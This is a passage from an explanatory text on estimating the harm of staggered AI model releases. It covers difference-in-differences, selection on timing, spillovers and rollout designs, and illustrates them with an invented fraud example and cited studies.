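| July | 31 | 27.1 to 34.9 | 33 | 2 (−1.9 to 5.9) |
| August | 32 | 26.5 to 37.5 | 37 | 5 (−0.5 to 10.5) |
| September | 33 | 25.6 to 40.4 | 41 | 8 (0.6 to 15.4) |
| December | 36 | 21.9 to 50.1 | 44 | 8 (−6.1 to 22.1) |

The estimated effect is 8 in both September and December, but only the September interval excludes zero. These intervals are too narrow because they treat the three standard deviations as known.

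Difference-in-differences put the September effect at 5 cases, while the forecast put it at 8. Fraud in the waiting regions rose from 44 to 50 over the summer. If it had also been rising by 1 a month before July, its September forecast would have been 47, which is 3 too low. The release added 8 − 3 = 5 cases if whatever caused that extra rise also reached the July cohort, and 8 if it affected only the waiting regions. The analyst therefore has to find out why fraud in the waiting regions rose faster than expected, for example by checking whether the same scams were circulating in both groups.

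### Why AI releases are harder to forecast

New York had 111 months of data before the first precinct adopted, and the forecasting rule for arrests seems to have been fairly stable. Records of total fraud may go back as far, but records of AI-assisted fraud do not, and its growth can change quickly as criminals adopt new tools and banks respond.

A small mistake about the shape of a trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Suppose AI-assisted fraud grows by 10 percent a month, from 12.10 cases in May to 13.31 in June. A straight line through those two figures is only 0.1 too low for July. For December it gives 20.6, but continued 10 percent growth would give 23.6. The analyst would blame the release for 3 cases it did not cause. Forecasting the logarithm of the rate avoids this error, but the forecast will be too high if growth slows.

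The baseline also includes the effects of earlier models. A forecast made in June 2026 extends a record from a period when people already used AI systems and developers kept releasing new ones. The gap between that forecast and the actual outcome therefore measures what one more release added to the usual flow of releases, which may be much less than the total harm from AI. If competitors start releasing models faster in the same month, the past pattern no longer holds, and the forecast no longer estimates the harm that would have occurred without the release.

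Staggered dates help less when they are close together. New York's precincts adopted over more than three years, so any unusual month came just after adoption for only some of them. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after its first customers got it, so a single wave of cyberattacks could have hit both groups soon after they got access.

All this favours short horizons, but an AI product may do little harm while few people use it. With 5 percent of residents using the assistant, July's 1.25 extra cases would fall well within the forecast interval, which extends 3.9 cases either side of the forecast. By the time enough people use the assistant to produce a larger effect, the forecast may be too uncertain to detect it. Forecasting is therefore better suited to sudden changes, such as removing a safeguard from a product that many people already use, than to a new product that spreads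 slowly.

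## Judging whether the timing depends on the harm

Comparing the July cohort with the waiting regions gave an estimated release effect of 5 extra fraud cases per 100,000 residents in September, while forecasting from the cohort's own past gave 8. The choice between these estimates depends on why those four regions went first and whether that reason is connected with how their fraud would have changed without the assistant. An analyst can't settle it by collecting more of the same data.

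### What the chooser knew

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, give an exact condition. Let ω_i stand for everything about region i that influenced the choice, apart from pure chance. Let ΔY_i(∞) be the change in the region's untreated fraud from the last month before the release to the first month after it. Parallel trends holds under every rule that the chooser might have applied to ω_i if and only if

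E[ΔY_i(∞) | ω_i] = E[ΔY_i(∞)]

The chooser's information must not have helped predict which regions' fraud was about to grow faster than average. With staggered dates, this must hold for every month-to-month change in the data.

The condition concerns what information a developer used, not how the developer used it. This suits AI releases, because an outsider may learn what a developer's staff looked at without learning how they weighed it. If the condition fails, at least one rule based on that information breaks parallel trends, but other rules may still preserve them. For example, suppose a developer with perfect foresight picks regions where fraud will be low over June and July combined. If fraud in those regions is 2 cases below its usual rate in both months, the change from June to July is unaffected.

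How much the condition demands depends on what the choice was based on.

| The choice depends on | What must be true of fraud without the release |
|---|---|
| Lasting traits of a region, such as its wealth | The traits may predict how much fraud there is, but not how it changes |
| Fraud up to the last month before the release | A region's departure from the average lasts in full, on average |
| The effect that the chooser expects from the product | Regions with large and small expected effects would have changed alike |
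| Anything at all, including future fraud | Every region changes by exactly the same amount |

An analyst can check the last requirement among the regions still waiting, and will almost always find that it fails. Anyone who uses difference-in-differences is therefore assuming that whoever chose the timing had limited knowledge or did not act on all of it.

Choosing when to adopt based on the expected effect is a problem only when that effect is related to how harm would have changed without adoption. For example, a bank may expect a large benefit because a wave of scams is about to reach it, and the same wave would raise its fraud if it didn't adopt.

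Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023), in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices*, study people who learn over time and decide again in each period. The parallel trends assumption can hold if people decide using only what they knew at the start and that knowledge doesn't predict the trend. It can also hold if they adopt early partly to find out how well the product works, because they can't act on results they don't have yet. It can hold even if they learn from using the product, as long as that experience gives them no information about what would happen without it.

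Bias arises when firms learn about their outcomes *without* the product and decide whether to adopt based on what they learn. Suppose every firm has a 20 percent chance of a security incident each month, and firms buy an AI security tool in July if and only if they had an incident in June. The tool has no effect. Among buyers, the share with an incident falls from 100 percent in June to 20 percent in July. Among the other firms, it rises from 0 to 20 percent. Difference-in-differences gives −80 − 20 = −100 percentage points, which wrongly implies that the tool greatly reduces incidents. Marx and colleagues prove that, under a rule like this one, parallel trends holds only if no firm's untreated outcome ever changes.

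A developer may wait for a trouble-free summer in the July regions, which already have the assistant, before opening the October regions. If its staff judge this by total fraud, a national wave of scams would delay the October release even if the assistant had not contributed to it. The release date would then depend on the fraud that would have occurred without the assistant, as well as on the assistant's effect.

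### Four releases with no effect

In each of the following cases the release has no effect on fraud, so any estimate other than zero is an error. The analyst tries three methods:

- The comparison group method is difference-in-differences from June to July.
- The trend forecast extends a straight line through the adopting regions' May and June figures.
- The mean forecast is their average from January to May, leaving out June because June's figure may have prompted the release.

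| Why these regions went first | Adopters in May, June and July | Waiting regions in June and July | Comparison group | Trend forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud there is always low | 30, 30, 33 | 44, 47 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Fraud there is growing fast | 28, 30, 32 | 44, 44.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +8 |
| June was unusually calm | 10, 6, 10 | 10, 10 | +4 | +8 | 0 |
| A new safeguard starts there in July | 30, 30, 27 | 44, 44 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

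In this case, the low-fraud regions adopted first. Fraud had been steady everywhere until a national wave of scams added 3 cases per 100,000 residents in July. The adopting regions started 14 cases lower than the others but changed by the same amount, so comparing the two groups gives the correct estimate. Both forecasts are wrong because they count the increase from the national wave as an effect of the release.

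In this case, the regions where fraud is growing fastest adopt first. Fraud was already rising by 2 a month in these regions and by 0.5 elsewhere, so comparing the two groups shows a false increase of 1.5 in July, which grows to 4.5 by September. The trend forecast is right because fraud keeps rising at the same rate. The mean forecast of 24 is too low, since these regions passed that level in March.

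*Access after a calm month.* A region that usually has 10 cases has only 6 in June, and the developer takes this as a sign that the region is ready. In July fraud returns to 10. This is *regression to the mean*: an unusually low figure is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to normal. The comparison shows 4 extra cases that access didn't cause, and the trend forecast doubles the error because a line through 10 and 6 leads to 2. Only the mean forecast is right. The comparison's error grows if the developer passes over regions that have just had a bad month. As Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, outcomes in the comparison group then tend to fall back towards normal.

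*A safeguard on the same date.* Banks in the adopting regions introduce a new payment check in July, and it prevents 3 cases. All three methods attribute those prevented cases to the release. If banks had introduced the check nationwide, the comparison between regions would have removed its effect. A check confined to the adopting regions doesn't show up in earlier data or in other regions, so the analyst has to learn about it from another source. If the developer supplied the check as part of the release, −3 is a correct estimate of the effect of the whole package, but not of the assistant without the check.

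When a release follows a calm month, the analyst can correct the comparison by measuring change from the January to May average instead of from June. The estimate becomes 0, and any national wave would still cancel out. But in the fast-growing regions, using that average raises the false increase from 1.5 to 6, because the gap has on average four months to change instead of one. The analyst therefore needs to know the developer's reasons for the timing before choosing the method.

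### How much of a gap is temporary

Most real cases lie somewhere between a purely lasting difference and a purely temporary one. Ghanem and colleagues model this with a number ρ, the share of a region's departure from the average that persists into the next period. If the choice depended only on information from before the release, then

bias = (ρ − 1) × (adopters' rate − others' rate, both before the release)

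None of June's shortfall persists after the calm month, so the bias is (0 − 1) × (6 − 10) = 4. If half of the shortfall had persisted, the bias would have been 2, and if all of it had persisted, the bias would have been zero. The bias has a further term if the chooser also foresaw shocks that came after the release.

The best-known example comes from job training. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed that trainees' earnings had typically dropped in the year before they enrolled, partly because the programmes were supposed to recruit the unemployed. Ghanem and colleagues applied their formula to National Supported Work, an American programme for which a randomised trial provides a benchmark. The estimated gain in earnings was $1,794 in the trial, but $3,621 using difference-in-differences with 15,992 people from outside the trial as the comparison group.

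Before the programme, the trainees had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. Between 60 and 70 percent of an earnings gap tended to last the three years between the two measurements, so the formula predicts an upward bias of about $3,700 to $4,800. The actual bias was also upward, but smaller, at $1,827. Allowing for as much selection on later shocks as on earlier ones lowers the prediction to between $1,600 and $2,800. When Ghanem and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age and education, the starting gap halved and the actual bias fell to $642.

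The trainees' earlier earnings gave little warning that parallel trends would fail. From 1974 to 1975 their earnings changed by only $198 more than the comparison group's, with a standard error of $280. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects via Dynamic Panel Data Methods* (2024) proves that when outcomes depend on their own past, parallel trends can fail even if earlier trends match exactly in unlimited data.

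The estimate for the Medicaid expansion looks less fragile. Weighted by population, the expanding states had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults in 2013 than the other states, but death rates persist so strongly from year to year that the formula implies little bias. Adjusting for county characteristics reduces the gap to 3.5 deaths and the estimated effect to a fall of 2.1 deaths, with a standard error of 2.2. States could still have acted on foreknowledge of later deaths, but Ghanem and colleagues argue that governors can hardly foresee bad weather or disease outbreaks a year ahead.

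In the invented country, the July cohort had 14 fewer cases in June than the waiting regions. If a tenth of that gap was temporary and had disappeared by September, that would account for 1.4 of the 5 extra cases.

### What the reasons for AI release dates imply

AI developers have two kinds of private information. Safety tests mostly help them predict what a product will do. Developers can act on those predictions without breaking parallel trends, as long as the predictions are unrelated to how harm would have changed without the product. Records of current attacks and misuse help them predict the harm that would occur without the product, and acting on those predictions usually biases the comparison.

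If developers release first to customers with good security, the early group will have fewer incidents than the rest. That difference alone doesn't bias the estimate, but groups with fewer incidents often have smaller changes too. Suppose vetted firms suffer 2 incidents a month and other firms 10, and attacks then rise by 20 percent everywhere. Incidents rise by 0.4 at the vetted firms and by 2 at the others, so a product with no effect appears to prevent 1.6 incidents a month. Comparing percentage changes would give an effect of zero. When changes are compared in absolute numbers, this kind of vetting therefore tends to make a release look too safe while attacks are increasing and too harmful while they are falling.

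Choosing early adopters for their importance can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose many of its early Mythos partners because so many people depend on their code. If attackers were increasingly targeting such organisations anyway, the partners resemble the fast-growing regions, and the estimate will overstate the harm caused by the release.

**Release after a risk test.** A risk test can make early customers different from later ones if it tests the customer rather than the product. If a firm gets access after 30 days without a security incident, some firms will pass by luck. Their incidents will return to normal once they have the product, making the release look more harmful than it is. The bias is largest when incidents fluctuate a lot, the test period is short, and the analyst uses that same period as the baseline. It disappears if the test measures something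 unrelated to later changes in incidents, such as whether staff have completed training.

Tests can also lead to new safeguards. For example, Anthropic added a classifier before it restored access to Fable 5. An analyst who attributed any later fall in harm to the model alone would overestimate the model's safety.

**Cautious jurisdictions adopt later.** The most likely error is again to make the release look too safe. Governments may delay a product because they correctly expect a surge in fraud, as the developer did with region C. But their caution may instead be a lasting habit unrelated to the trend in fraud. The estimate can then still be wrong if cautious governments take other measures while they wait. If their new banking rules cut fraud by 3 cases in the waiting regions, a harmless release appears to have added 3 cases in the regions that went first.

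When the most eager customers adopt first, the direction of the bias depends on why they were eager. Fast-growing companies may want an AI assistant early because they are taking on more customers and processing more payments, which also brings more fraud. The release then looks more harmful than it is. Customers for a security product may be eager because they have just been attacked. If a firm that usually has 10 incidents a month has 14 in June, adopts the product, and has 10 in July, the product seems to have prevented 4, even if incidents would have returned to 10 without it.

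For general-purpose assistants, rapid growth seems the more plausible reason for eagerness, so the estimate probably overstates the harm. For security models, a recent attack is at least as plausible a reason, and the analyst should ask each applicant when its last serious incident occurred.

### Methods that do not need parallel trends

If the gap between adopters and the rest was already changing before adoption, the analyst can extend that change instead of assuming it stops. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops this idea for several adoption dates. Where fraud was growing fast, the gap between adopters and waiting regions went from −15.5 in May to −14 in June. Extending that change in a straight line gives −12.5 for July, which matches the actual gap, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. Cohorts that adopt later have longer pre-adoption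 records, so the analyst can fit curves as well as straight lines.

But extending the gap makes the calm-month error worse. In that example, the gap was 0 in May and −4 in June, so a straight line through them gives −8 in July. The actual July gap is 0, so the estimate is 8 extra cases, compared with 4 from ordinary difference-in-differences.

#### Interactive fixed effects

A more flexible approach allows shared events to affect regions by different amounts:

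Y_it(∞) = η_i + θ_t + λ_iF_t + e_it

Here η_i, θ_t and e_it are the region level, shared shift and remainder from the usual model, and the product λ_iF_t is new. Economists call this an *interactive fixed effects* model. F_t might be the activity of online scammers in month t, and λ_i the region's exposure to them. If F_t never changes, the model reduces to parallel trends, and if F_t rises by the same amount each month, every region has its own straight-line trend.

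Methods for estimating such models usually need many time periods or extra assumptions. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (Callaway and Tsyawo, 2023) shows that differences in adoption dates can supply the missing information. A simple version needs only three groups. Suppose again that the release has no effect, and that fraud changes as follows.

| | April to June | June to September |
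|---|---|---|
| July cohort | +6 | +10 |
| October cohort | +4 | +7 |
| Never | +2 | +4 |

Before the release, fraud rose by 4 more in the July cohort than in the never group, and by 2 more in the October cohort, so relative to the never group the July cohort is twice as exposed as the October cohort. Over the summer, fraud rose by 3 more in the October cohort than in the never group, so it should rise by 6 more in the July cohort. The never group's rise was 4, which makes the July cohort's predicted rise 4 + 6 = 10. The observed rise was also 10, so the estimated effect is zero. Ordinary difference-in-differences, with the two waiting groups weighted equally, would subtract their average rise of 5.5 and estimate an effect of 4.5.

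With R such shared influences, Callaway and Tsyawo's method requires at least R + 1 periods before adoption. The waiting groups must also differ in their exposure to these influences, because the calculation divides by that difference. One of the two waiting groups gets access in October, so the method can't estimate effects from then on. *Identification and estimation of treatment effects in a linear factor model* (2025) offers another estimator for short records. It accounts for the hidden influences by using the relation between earlier and later outcomes.

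None of this helps with a safeguard that starts on the release date. If F_t was constant until July, the data from before then contain no information about which regions a change in F_t would affect most.

#### Finding regions with the same past

An analyst can compare adopters with untreated groups that had the same distribution of outcomes just before adoption, rather than adjust for differences between regions. Callaway, Dyal and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Beyond Parallel Trends*. If the analyst finds such a group, comparing outcome levels after adoption gives the right answer under parallel trends and under several rival assumptions. For the July cohort, the analyst would need waiting regions that also had about 30 fraud cases in June, with a similar spread across towns or districts. There may be none, and then the method gives no estimate. Callaway and colleagues regard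 that as an advantage, since an estimate from very different groups would depend heavily on the assumption behind it.

Matching regions on June cases alone can still mislead if the choice of when to adopt also depended on lasting traits. Suppose two regions each have 6 cases in June. One usually has 10 and got access after its unusually low June, while the other always has 6 and doesn't have access yet. In July the adopter returns to 10 and its match stays at 6, so the comparison again shows a false increase of 4.

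Zhang therefore matches units that have similar latest outcomes and similar long earlier records. Temporary shocks fade while lasting traits affect the whole record, so regions with similar long records probably have similar traits. The approach needs many earlier periods, so it can't be used for most AI-specific harms, though it may be usable for total fraud.

Zhang applied the method to American family-planning programmes, which were more likely to start in counties with high recent fertility. It gave larger reductions in fertility than difference-in-differences did, and the gap grew over time. Simple regression to the mean would have produced the opposite pattern, because unusually high fertility should fall even without a programme, and difference-in-differences would then overstate the reduction. Knowing that adoption followed high past outcomes is thus not always enough to determine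 the direction of the bias.

#### When the average stays still

Marx and colleagues describe one assumption under which it doesn't matter how the chooser picked the first regions. If the average untreated outcome across *all* regions would have stayed the same, then

effect on adopters = change in the overall average ÷ share of regions that adopted

The formula divides the change in the national average by the share of regions that adopt. If a third of regions adopt and the average rises by 1 case per 100,000 residents, the estimated effect in those regions is 3 cases per 100,000. Temporary highs and lows cancel out in the national average, so selecting calm regions does not bias the estimate if there are enough regions. But the formula counts any national change as an effect of the release. In the invented country, the average over all twelve regions rose from 39.3 in June to 47 in September,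 so the formula would give an implausible effect of 23 cases.

#### Selection that repeats every month

Staggered dates create a further problem if the developer keeps choosing which regions to open next. Suppose it reviews the waiting regions each month and opens any where fraud has recently been low. Regions still waiting in September had too much fraud to be opened in July or August, so average fraud in this group is high partly because the low-fraud regions have left it. If periods of high or low fraud last several months, comparing the regions opened in July with those still waiting makes the release look safer than it is.

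*Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) acknowledges that its method is limited when adoption timing depends on the harm. The method works best if no other cohort adopts during the months under study, or if lasting traits alone determine the adoption dates. A developer that fixes the whole release schedule in advance avoids the problem, because later fraud can't affect who remains in the comparison group.

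### Early users and later ones

A correct estimate for early users can still be a poor guide to later harm. Suppose the assistant adds 1 fraud case per 100,000 careful users and 9 per 100,000 careless ones. If 90 percent of vetted users are careful, it adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 cases per 100,000 of them. If only half of the general public is careful, it adds 5 per 100,000 after general release. A developer that expected the vetted users' rate to hold after general release would underestimate the added fraud.

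If the analyst can tell careful users from careless ones, reweighting the early results gives the right forecast, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. This works only if the early users include enough careless people to measure the effect on them, and if the careless people who passed the vetting resemble those who didn't apply or were refused.

Reweighting fails completely for people whom vetting is meant to exclude. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use the assistant for fraud, and each would cheat 50 people a month. Opening it to a million people would let in 100 swindlers, who would cheat 5,000 people a month. If vetting had stopped every swindler, the analyst would correctly find that the pilot caused none of this fraud. A larger pilot would only narrow the uncertainty about vetted users.

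When adopters choose their timing by the effect they expect, difference-in-differences can still be unbiased, but early results are unrepresentative of later ones. If eager customers adopt first, early results may overstate later harm, much as Allcott's first energy trials overstated later savings. Heavy users of an AI product may encounter its failures more often than the casual users who come later, although they may also be better at spotting them.

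The two errors can add up. Suppose a product causes 2 extra incidents a month at each vetted firm and 8 at each firm that gets it later. Attacks are rising, and the comparison understates the effect on vetted firms by 1.6, as in the earlier example. The analyst reports 0.4 extra incidents, 7.6 fewer than the product will cause at each later firm. An accurate estimate for the vetted firms would remove 1.6 of that shortfall. The other 6 come from the difference between the two groups of firms, and reanalyzing the vetted firms' incidents alone can't remove them.

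## Harm that crosses borders and comparison groups that disappear

If the developer had assigned the release dates at random, the July cohort would differ from the waiting regions only by chance. The estimate of 5 extra fraud cases could still be badly wrong, because a swindler with access in a July region can cheat someone in a region that doesn't have the assistant yet. In their analysis of random adoption dates, Athey and Imbens assume that one unit's adoption date has no effect on another unit's outcome, which randomization can't ensure.

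The September forecast was 8 cases too low for the July cohort and, assuming the same earlier trend, 3 too low for the waiting regions. Suppose the 3 came not from a national wave of scams but from swindlers in the July regions who used the assistant to cheat people elsewhere. Then the release added 8 cases in the July cohort and 3 in the waiting regions. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows what difference-in-differences measures in such a case:

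estimate = total effect on adopters − average spillover onto the comparison group

Here that is 8 − 3 = 5. The total effect compares adopters with a world in which nobody had access. The table shows how much the estimate can differ from the national effect when all twelve regions have equal populations.

| What the release does | July cohort | Waiting regions | Estimate | Average over all regions |
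|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds fraud only where people have access | +5 | 0 | +5 | +1.7 |
| Lets swindlers in July regions cheat people elsewhere too | +8 | +3 | +5 | +4.7 |
| Lets them pick victims anywhere in the country | +5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Adds fraud in July regions, but banks there warn banks elsewhere | +5 | −2 | +7 | +0.3 |
| Protects July regions and drives swindlers elsewhere | −3 | +1.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

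Two releases can both produce an estimate of 5 even if one does nearly three times as much harm nationally as the other. If scammers choose victims regardless of region, the estimate is zero no matter how much harm they do.

Defensive use causes different errors. If banks in the July regions use the assistant to spot swindlers' accounts and warn banks elsewhere, fraud falls in the comparison group and the release looks more harmful than it is. If better defences push swindlers into other regions, the release seems to prevent fraud that it has only moved. Police protection raises the same problem. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026) revisits car thefts in Buenos Aires after police began guarding certain blocks in 1994. Thieves might have moved to nearby blocks or stayed away from those too,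 so it was hard to know which unguarded blocks could serve as a comparison.

### Counting by victim or by swindler

The fraud rate so far counts the victims who live in a region. An analyst could instead count the frauds that people in the region commit, wherever the victims live. If July swindlers add 8 cases per 100,000 residents in their own four regions and 3 in the other eight, the extra cases per 100,000 residents of the July regions are

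(4 × 8 + 8 × 3) ÷ 4 = 14

Counting fraud by where the swindlers are avoids the spillover, because swindlers in the waiting regions don't have the assistant, though they may still lose victims to better-equipped rivals. Swindlers are hard to locate, however. Banks know which account received the money, but its holder may be an accomplice in another region. A regional government will still want a count of victims among its residents, since its job is to protect them.

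### Measuring exposure to other regions' access

If the analyst keeps counting victims, they need to know which waiting regions the release could have reached. An *exposure mapping* is a rule that turns other units' access into a measure of how exposed each unit is. Celli and colleagues write it as

S_i = Σ w_ij D_j

where D_j is 1 if region j has access and 0 otherwise, w_ij is the strength of j's influence on i, and the sum covers all regions except i. For fraud, w_ij could be the share of region i's losses that went to accounts in region j before the release. A waiting region that sent 20 percent of its losses to one July region and 10 percent to another has an exposure of 0.3.

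Butts shows that an analyst can estimate the total effect if spillovers stop at some known distance and the comparison group contains only units beyond it. These units must also satisfy parallel trends. In a staggered rollout, the analyst has to drop a waiting region from the comparison group once a neighbour's access exposes it to spillovers. The group will still include affected regions if the analyst sets the distance too short, but few regions will remain if it is too long.

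The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion. American Empowerment Zones gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with rejected applicants, which were mostly far away, and found a significant fall in poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Butts suggests that the zones may also have helped the areas just outside them, which would hide the benefit in the second comparison. Distance is a sensible way to trace such spillovers from a local programme, but a scammer can reach a victim 500 miles away as easily as one next door, so an analyst of AI fraud would need to trace them with data on payments or calls.

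*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) splits the total effect into a *switching effect*, which comes from a unit's own access, and a spillover from other units' access. If the July regions receive the same spillover of 3 cases as the waiting regions, their 8 extra cases consist of 5 from their own access and 3 from access elsewhere. The ordinary estimate of 5 is then right for a regional government that wants to know how many cases its own decision added. A national regulator would need the total effect in both groups, which is 8 extra cases in the July regions and 3 in the waiting regions.

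Tagawa's method estimates the switching effect by comparing adopters with never-adopters that have the same exposure. For the total effect, the comparison group must instead have the exposure that adopters would have had in the alternative under study, such as no release. The analyst must fix the exposure mapping before analysing outcomes, which also prevents them from choosing the mapping that gives the most convenient result. In an application to American community health centres, Tagawa compared counties that had a centre with counties that had none within 75 miles. Part of the estimated fall in mortality came from centres in other counties.

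Sometimes all units are exposed, or nobody knows which ones are. Celli and colleagues show that comparison groups then can't recover the total effect, but forecasts from pre-release data can, both for adopters and for the whole population. These forecasts rely on stationarity, which a national wave of scams would break, and they can't separate the effect of a region's own access from spillovers.

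### Learning from the share of people with access

A developer that gives access to a randomly chosen and growing share of users can look for spillovers by tracking the gap in outcomes between users with and without access. Without spillovers, the gap should stay roughly the same as the share rises. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn experiment in which the gap shrank. The experiment took place in a competitive marketplace, where a new feature helps each user less as more of their competitors get it.

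Their most general test checks whether users whose own access didn't change between two stages saw larger changes in outcomes when more of their contacts or competitors gained access. It then randomly reshuffles other users' access to see how often chance produces as strong a pattern. The test doesn't require a correct map of who affects whom, but a poor guess makes spillovers harder to detect. A more powerful version assumes that the passage of time affects all users equally. Neither version measures how much harm the spillovers cause.

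Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, estimate the difference between giving everyone access and giving it to nobody. They plot the average outcome across the whole population, including people without access, against the share with access, and extend the curve to 100 percent. Suppose average fraud is 40 cases per 100,000 with nobody on the assistant, 41 when a random 10 percent have it, and 42.4 at 20 percent. The curve through these points is

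average fraud = 40 + 8p + 20p²

where p is the share with access. At p = 1 it reaches 68, so full release would add 28 cases. A straight line from the first point to the last would give only 12. If chance raised the last figure by just 0.1, the curve's answer would jump from 28 to 32.5.

The method requires a random order of access, spillovers that don't change over time, and a limit on how many people's access can interact to affect one person. With a limit of two, the curve is a quadratic like the one above. A scam that works only once half of a town uses the assistant would violate this limit. A background trend can also cause large errors. If fraud would have risen by 1 case anyway between the start and the 10 percent stage, a straight line through those two points would overstate the effect of full release by 10 cases. The analyst can subtract the trend if enough people remain unaffected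 by the release throughout, but widespread spillovers leave few such people.

In *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023) use the stages of a rollout to choose between models of who affects whom. They fit each model to all stages but one, predict the stage left out, repeat this for every stage, and pick the model with the smallest average error. The chosen model may still be wrong, because the candidates may not include a correct one. Each stage must also last long enough for spillovers to settle. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 went to a few chosen organisations for at most 13 days, so none of these methods could have used it.

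### When nobody is left without AI

A region that the release hasn't reached at all may still have AI. Scammers there may already use a rival assistant or a model with downloadable weights. Suppose 6 of the 36 cases that the July cohort would have had without the release came from such tools. The release added 5 cases, so AI assistants together added 11. Difference-in-differences measures only the cases that the new product adds to those from its substitutes. If the new assistant is no better for fraud than its rivals, it adds none. Several interchangeable products could therefore each look harmless, even though removing all of them would prevent 6 cases.

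The comparison group can also change during the rollout. Suppose a rival assistant launches everywhere in August. It adds 5 fraud cases in the waiting regions but only 1 in the July cohort, where swindlers already have a similar tool. The estimated effect drops from 5 to 1 even though fraud in the July cohort rises. An analyst who didn't know about the rival might conclude that the original assistant had become safer.

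People in waiting regions may also use the assistant themselves, for example through an account in another region. If 20 percent of residents in the July cohort and 8 percent of residents elsewhere use it, and users suffer 25 extra frauds per 100,000, the release adds 5 frauds per 100,000 residents in the July cohort and 2 in the waiting regions. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of 3. Dividing 3 by the difference in use, 0.12, gives the correct figure of 25 per 100,000 users, provided that users in both groups face the same added risk and non-users face none. If the assistant launches worldwide on a single day, there are no waiting regions to compare with.

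A software company shows how quickly a comparison group can disappear. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (accepted code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The main sample has 451 developers who adopted AI tools at different times, which they chose themselves, and 113 who never did, according to usage logs.

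After Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only 36 developers had any month without recorded AI use, and those months totaled 61 developer-months. He and colleagues estimated how much more AI users' output changed than non-users' after each of three model releases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimate was +0.16 log points, and the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.09. For Opus 4.6 it was −0.25, with a standard error of about 0.18. The Opus 4.6 estimate is compatible with anything from a relative fall of about 45 percent to a rise of about 10 percent, so it is little evidence of whether the newer model helped its users.

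The choice of method mattered more as the comparison group shrank. A regression with a separate term for each calendar month estimated the gain from adopting AI at 22 percent. With only developers who hadn't yet adopted as the comparison group, imputation gave 14 percent and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave 18 percent, and neither estimate was significant at the 5 percent level. He et al. argue that these methods attribute too much of the steep rise in output in early 2026 to calendar time, because output also rose among the few remaining non-users.

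Of the 113 supposed never-adopters, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. Reclassifying them, and moving 87 other developers' adoption dates earlier, raised the baseline estimate from 42 to 51 percent. Non-adopters were also exposed to AI through code review. After June 2025, 82 percent of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not their author used AI. The load on each human reviewer roughly doubled. Adopters' colleagues shared this burden, so a comparison of adopters with non-adopters can miss it. Average output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5, if none of the rise common to all developers came from AI, and 2.09, if all of it did.

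Random assignment doesn't solve this problem if people refuse to go without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was running an experiment in which developers did some tasks with AI and others without. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. Among developers from METR's earlier study, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. Among new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 percent. METR warned that the true gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment, which it began to redesign.

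### When the product changes during the rollout

The usual definition of an effect also assumes that every adopter gets the same treatment. Athey and Imbens describe a stronger assumption, *invariance to history*, under which the outcome in a given month depends on whether a unit has adopted by then but not on when it adopted. Randomizing adoption dates can't guarantee that either assumption holds.

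Suppose the assistant adds 5 fraud cases a month in the July cohort through September, and 2 a month from October. An update may have made the assistant safer, or residents may have learned to recognise its scams. The October cohort can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Extra cases per month | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| July cohort, under either explanation | 5 | 2 |
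| October cohort, if an update made the assistant safer | not yet released | 2 |
| October cohort, if residents learn from experience | not yet released | 5 |

This works only if the two cohorts would respond alike to the same version and the four regions without access still provide a clean comparison. Averaging the effects by time since adoption would hide the difference. The average for the first month of access is 3.5, and if the update explains the fall, that is not the effect of either version.

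The company study couldn't make this distinction. Its developers used Cursor mostly before the June 2025 target and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly after it, so the effect of switching tools was hard to separate from other changes over time. The logs didn't record which model each developer used. For a release like Fable 5, which returned from its shutdown with a new classifier, the analyst should estimate separate effects for the versions before and after the shutdown.

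### What the analyst can still estimate

When harm crosses borders, comparing larger units can help. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) discusses designs that group closely connected people and give whole groups access together. In the invented country, the developer could combine regions whose residents often defraud one another. If two-thirds of the spillover stayed within the new groups, the error it causes in the comparison would fall from 3 cases to 1. But the twelve regions might become four groups, and chance differences between so few groups could easily exceed the error that grouping removed.

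An analyst can reduce the influence of rival products and updates by using a shorter window that ends the day before a competitor launches or the developer changes a safeguard. But few people may be using the product by then, and slower harms won't have appeared.

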